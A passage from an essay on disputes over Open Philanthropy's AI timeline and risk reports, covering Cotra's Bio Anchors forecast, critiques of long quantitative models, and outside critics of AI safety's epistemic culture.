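Two philosophers replied to the charge against Oxford on the EA Forum, where Yudkowsky had also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One of them, Toby Ord, had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to draw a curve showing the chance of AGI by each year. He reported eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, which was also his own. These forecasts were recorded at the time and, though they cover only eight people, they contradict the claim that Oxford's researchers generally expected a wait of 30 years or more. *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is at the edge of what Yudkowsky considered too low.

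William MacAskill admitted that his dates had been wrong. He remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the foundation generally expected it sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people the foundation treated as senior advisers. The two took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so in public, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

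If these memories are accurate, they weaken the charge that nobody with influence took early dates seriously, but they count against the idea that the reports made the foundation's reasoning public. Outsiders read a long argument for a median of 2050 while some of the people advising the foundation's staff expected AI much earlier. One reader recalled that Cotra had mentioned some advisers' shorter timelines in footnotes, but a mention like that doesn't give readers an argument they can check.

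People's accounts of what others believed were often unreliable. In a later online dispute, a critic accused Anthropic's chief executive and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down their fears for political reasons. Shlegeris, who regularly talked to the foundation's former AI researchers, called this a caricature of their views. The critic apologised for confusing current leaders' beliefs with habits common in the wider community. Another participant had come to think that many people just below the leaders had sensible beliefs, but that this made surprisingly little difference to the organisation's priorities. This resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between being allowed to disagree and controlling the money.

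### The argument against long models

After Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026, the dispute turned to whether such reports were a good way to reason. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report full of equations, and can choose a sincere author whose conclusion won't shock it. To argue that length and equations are only a small part of a report's value, the commenter retold an old story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks the spot with chalk, and bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

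The story is a good warning against being impressed by length, but a factory manager can open the machine to see whether the engineer was right. Readers of a forecast for 2050 have to wait, and until then an expert's tacit knowledge is at least as hard to verify as an equation.

Another critic explained when to trust a chain of rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, some errors cancel out, and their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. The critic tried estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States from guesses about how often people buy a car and how long each sale takes. The answer was a tenth of the true number, even though every guess concerned something familiar. One wildly wrong guess spoils the calculation. The critic therefore trusted such estimates for malaria nets, where people can measure each part, but not for the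 arrival of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Averaging several estimates doesn't solve this problem if the method behind them is unsound. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander had defended Cotra's odder anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out. The critic imagined a government economist whose 2.5% growth forecast includes a 10% chance that the economy vanishes because Christ returns and ends all work, and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and make it 100,000 times larger. These extremes might roughly cancel, but nobody would still trust the 2.5% forecast.

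Cotra's largest known error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, an ordinary quantity with published data, though the example does raise fair doubts about the evolution anchor. This one bad input ruined the estimate, and averaging over the anchors couldn't correct it because they all relied on similar assumptions about algorithms.

### Whether Cotra had room to choose the answer

A commenter under Alexander's review suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. The commenter thought that if she had used a better figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again, and suspected the same of Carlsmith's 5%. Cotra and Carlsmith both later changed their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them, and Cotra wrote that her changes came mostly from thinking and conversation.

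Alexander replied that Cotra had had little freedom, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. But Cotra also cited a 2013 study of six fields, which she hadn't examined in detail because most of it concerned older kinds of software. Her adviser Christiano thought this study implied that the computation needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months. Cotra lowered the published rates, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in doing so. The commenter added that her 2022 revision changed about five parts of the model, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

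Cotra therefore had enough freedom to produce an earlier date, but this doesn't show that she chose the later one to please anyone. An author who feels uncomfortable with a shocking answer may check the inputs behind it more carefully than those behind a dull one. The finished report would look the same with or without this bias, so publishing the inputs doesn't reveal it.

Yudkowsky made a similar point to Kokotajlo, who had used Cotra's spreadsheet to get a median of about 2030. If the same model can give 2030 or 2050, he asked, why not admit that the intuition comes first? Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, and that his own intuitions still played a central part. He said he used the spreadsheet to express and refine them, and to see what someone would have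 to believe to get each date.

### The defence of explicit inputs

Alexander argued that the history of Cotra's report is encouraging for forecasting, because correcting just two of her published figures gives a date that would have looked remarkably foresighted six years later.

Some readers noticed early that the forecast of algorithmic progress was the weak point. Nostalgebraist remarked that it rested on one paper about image recognition and advised readers to trust the results even less because of this. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly expected faster progress. Readers are still checking Cotra's work. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a point from one of his commenters, David Schneider-Joseph, about another of her estimates. Even so, publishing a model helps people who open the spreadsheet much more than people who hear only its conclusion.

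Shah defended the method as the worst way of predicting AI timelines except for all the others people had tried. He admitted that Cotra's comparison between natural and artificial designs was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense" and that only a short document of examples supported it. To trust it more, he would want a fixed rule for choosing what to compare, more examples, and the same test on technology from 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap between the two stays constant.

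Another participant objected that the best available argument can still be too weak to act on. People could produce a crazy argument for almost any year, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. Shah replied that he had used the word "crazy" loosely, and that he gave Cotra's framework a medium chance of being a generally good way to think about the subject. He also thought the foundation deserved credit for acting on a chance of AGI within 20 years when most people were ignoring it. But that credit belongs mainly to the foundation's 2016 judgement, which came before the long reports on AI.

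Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had commented on cluster thinking in 2014, didn't agree with everything in the reports, but he thought it was a step forward that people could argue at that level of detail. He granted that the authors' jobs at a large funder complicated matters a little. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors had been earnest, but thought they had failed at the harder task of keeping their beliefs independent of what their funders and friends wanted to hear.

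Reputation can also give a guess authority, even without equations. Shah observed that many people defer to Yudkowsky, just as others deferred to Open Philanthropy, and that both groups underestimate how much they do it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes the related complaint that newcomers to effective altruism tend to know about Yudkowsky's successes but not about his earlier predictions that now look overconfident. This problem may be worse for essays than for reports, because an essayist who gives few dates and probabilities is harder to catch in a mistake.

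### Critics from outside the field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety produce and share knowledge. They examined four activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, writing safety research, and running prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Members of the community then take its ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations. In a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed asked how AGI had gone from speculation to something policymakers and journalists treat as inevitable.

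The history of the reports fits much of this description. Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts, ran a contest about them and funded groups that used them. Several reviewers of one report later wrote forecasts of their own. A group this closely connected can repeat its own mistakes without noticing. But the study describes how a community works and doesn't test whether its forecasts are accurate. A small group can also be right about something before others take an interest.

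Academic review is the usual remedy for insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers working outside universities escaped some of academia's bad habits but may also have lost some of its strengths. Karnofsky pointed out in *Where AI forecasting stands today* that Open Philanthropy's reports did have outside reviewers. Universities may not be fully independent either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, contributors to the special issue that included Ahmed's study argued that a few wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

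In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the probabilities themselves. They accepted that evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but noted that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort on alien invasions. They argued that putting a number on speculation makes it look like measurement. They made an exception for purely physical systems, such as asteroids, whose paths astronomers can calculate, but nobody has equations for how companies and governments will handle AI.

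The enormous spread of estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers supports them, since a government could justify almost any policy by choosing which reviewer to believe.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. The reply argues that probabilities make it possible to see who is usually right about AI, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and predictions in words. This is a good argument for forecasts of test scores or spending, but it is much weaker for the chance of extinction, because nobody can build a track record on that question.

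Other readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that strict policies are unnecessary or would increase the risk. Alexander similarly warned against concluding that everything is fine because a forecast is unreliable. The objection is sound, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. It supports policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted.

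### Whether reports replaced essays

On each main question that Open Philanthropy investigated, at least one influential essay or book still came out at about the same time as the reports or later.

| Question | Long report | Essay, book or story |
|---|---|---|
| When might powerful AI arrive? | Cotra (2020) | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (2024) |
| Might it destroy humanity's future? | Carlsmith (2021) | Ord, *The Precipice* (2020); Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) |
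| How fast might it improve? | Davidson (2023) | Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* (2025) |
| Why does this century matter so much? | None | Karnofsky's blog series (2021) |

A list like this shows that people kept writing essays, but not how many people read or used them. No published count of citations or course readings seems to compare the two forms. The nearest thing to a survey is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024. The interviewer asked what would happen with AI, which research would reduce the risk most and what mistakes the community had made, but the main questions didn't cover which documents had shaped people's views.

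The remaining evidence is anecdotal, and most of it suggests that essays are the way to reach a wide audience. One participant in the December exchange called *AI 2027* the AI safety community's most successful public output. Ahmed and colleagues opened their study with an imaginary student who enters the field through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and online forums. Karnofsky wrote his blog series because the reports were too dense for most people.

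Specialists appear to use both forms. Shah said the line of work that began with Cotra's report and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete had most influenced his views on timelines. For the disagreement about the chance of disaster, he recommended Paul Christiano's essay *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* and didn't mention Carlsmith's report. Kokotajlo used Cotra's spreadsheet for his dates but modelled *AI 2027* on his own 2021 blog post.
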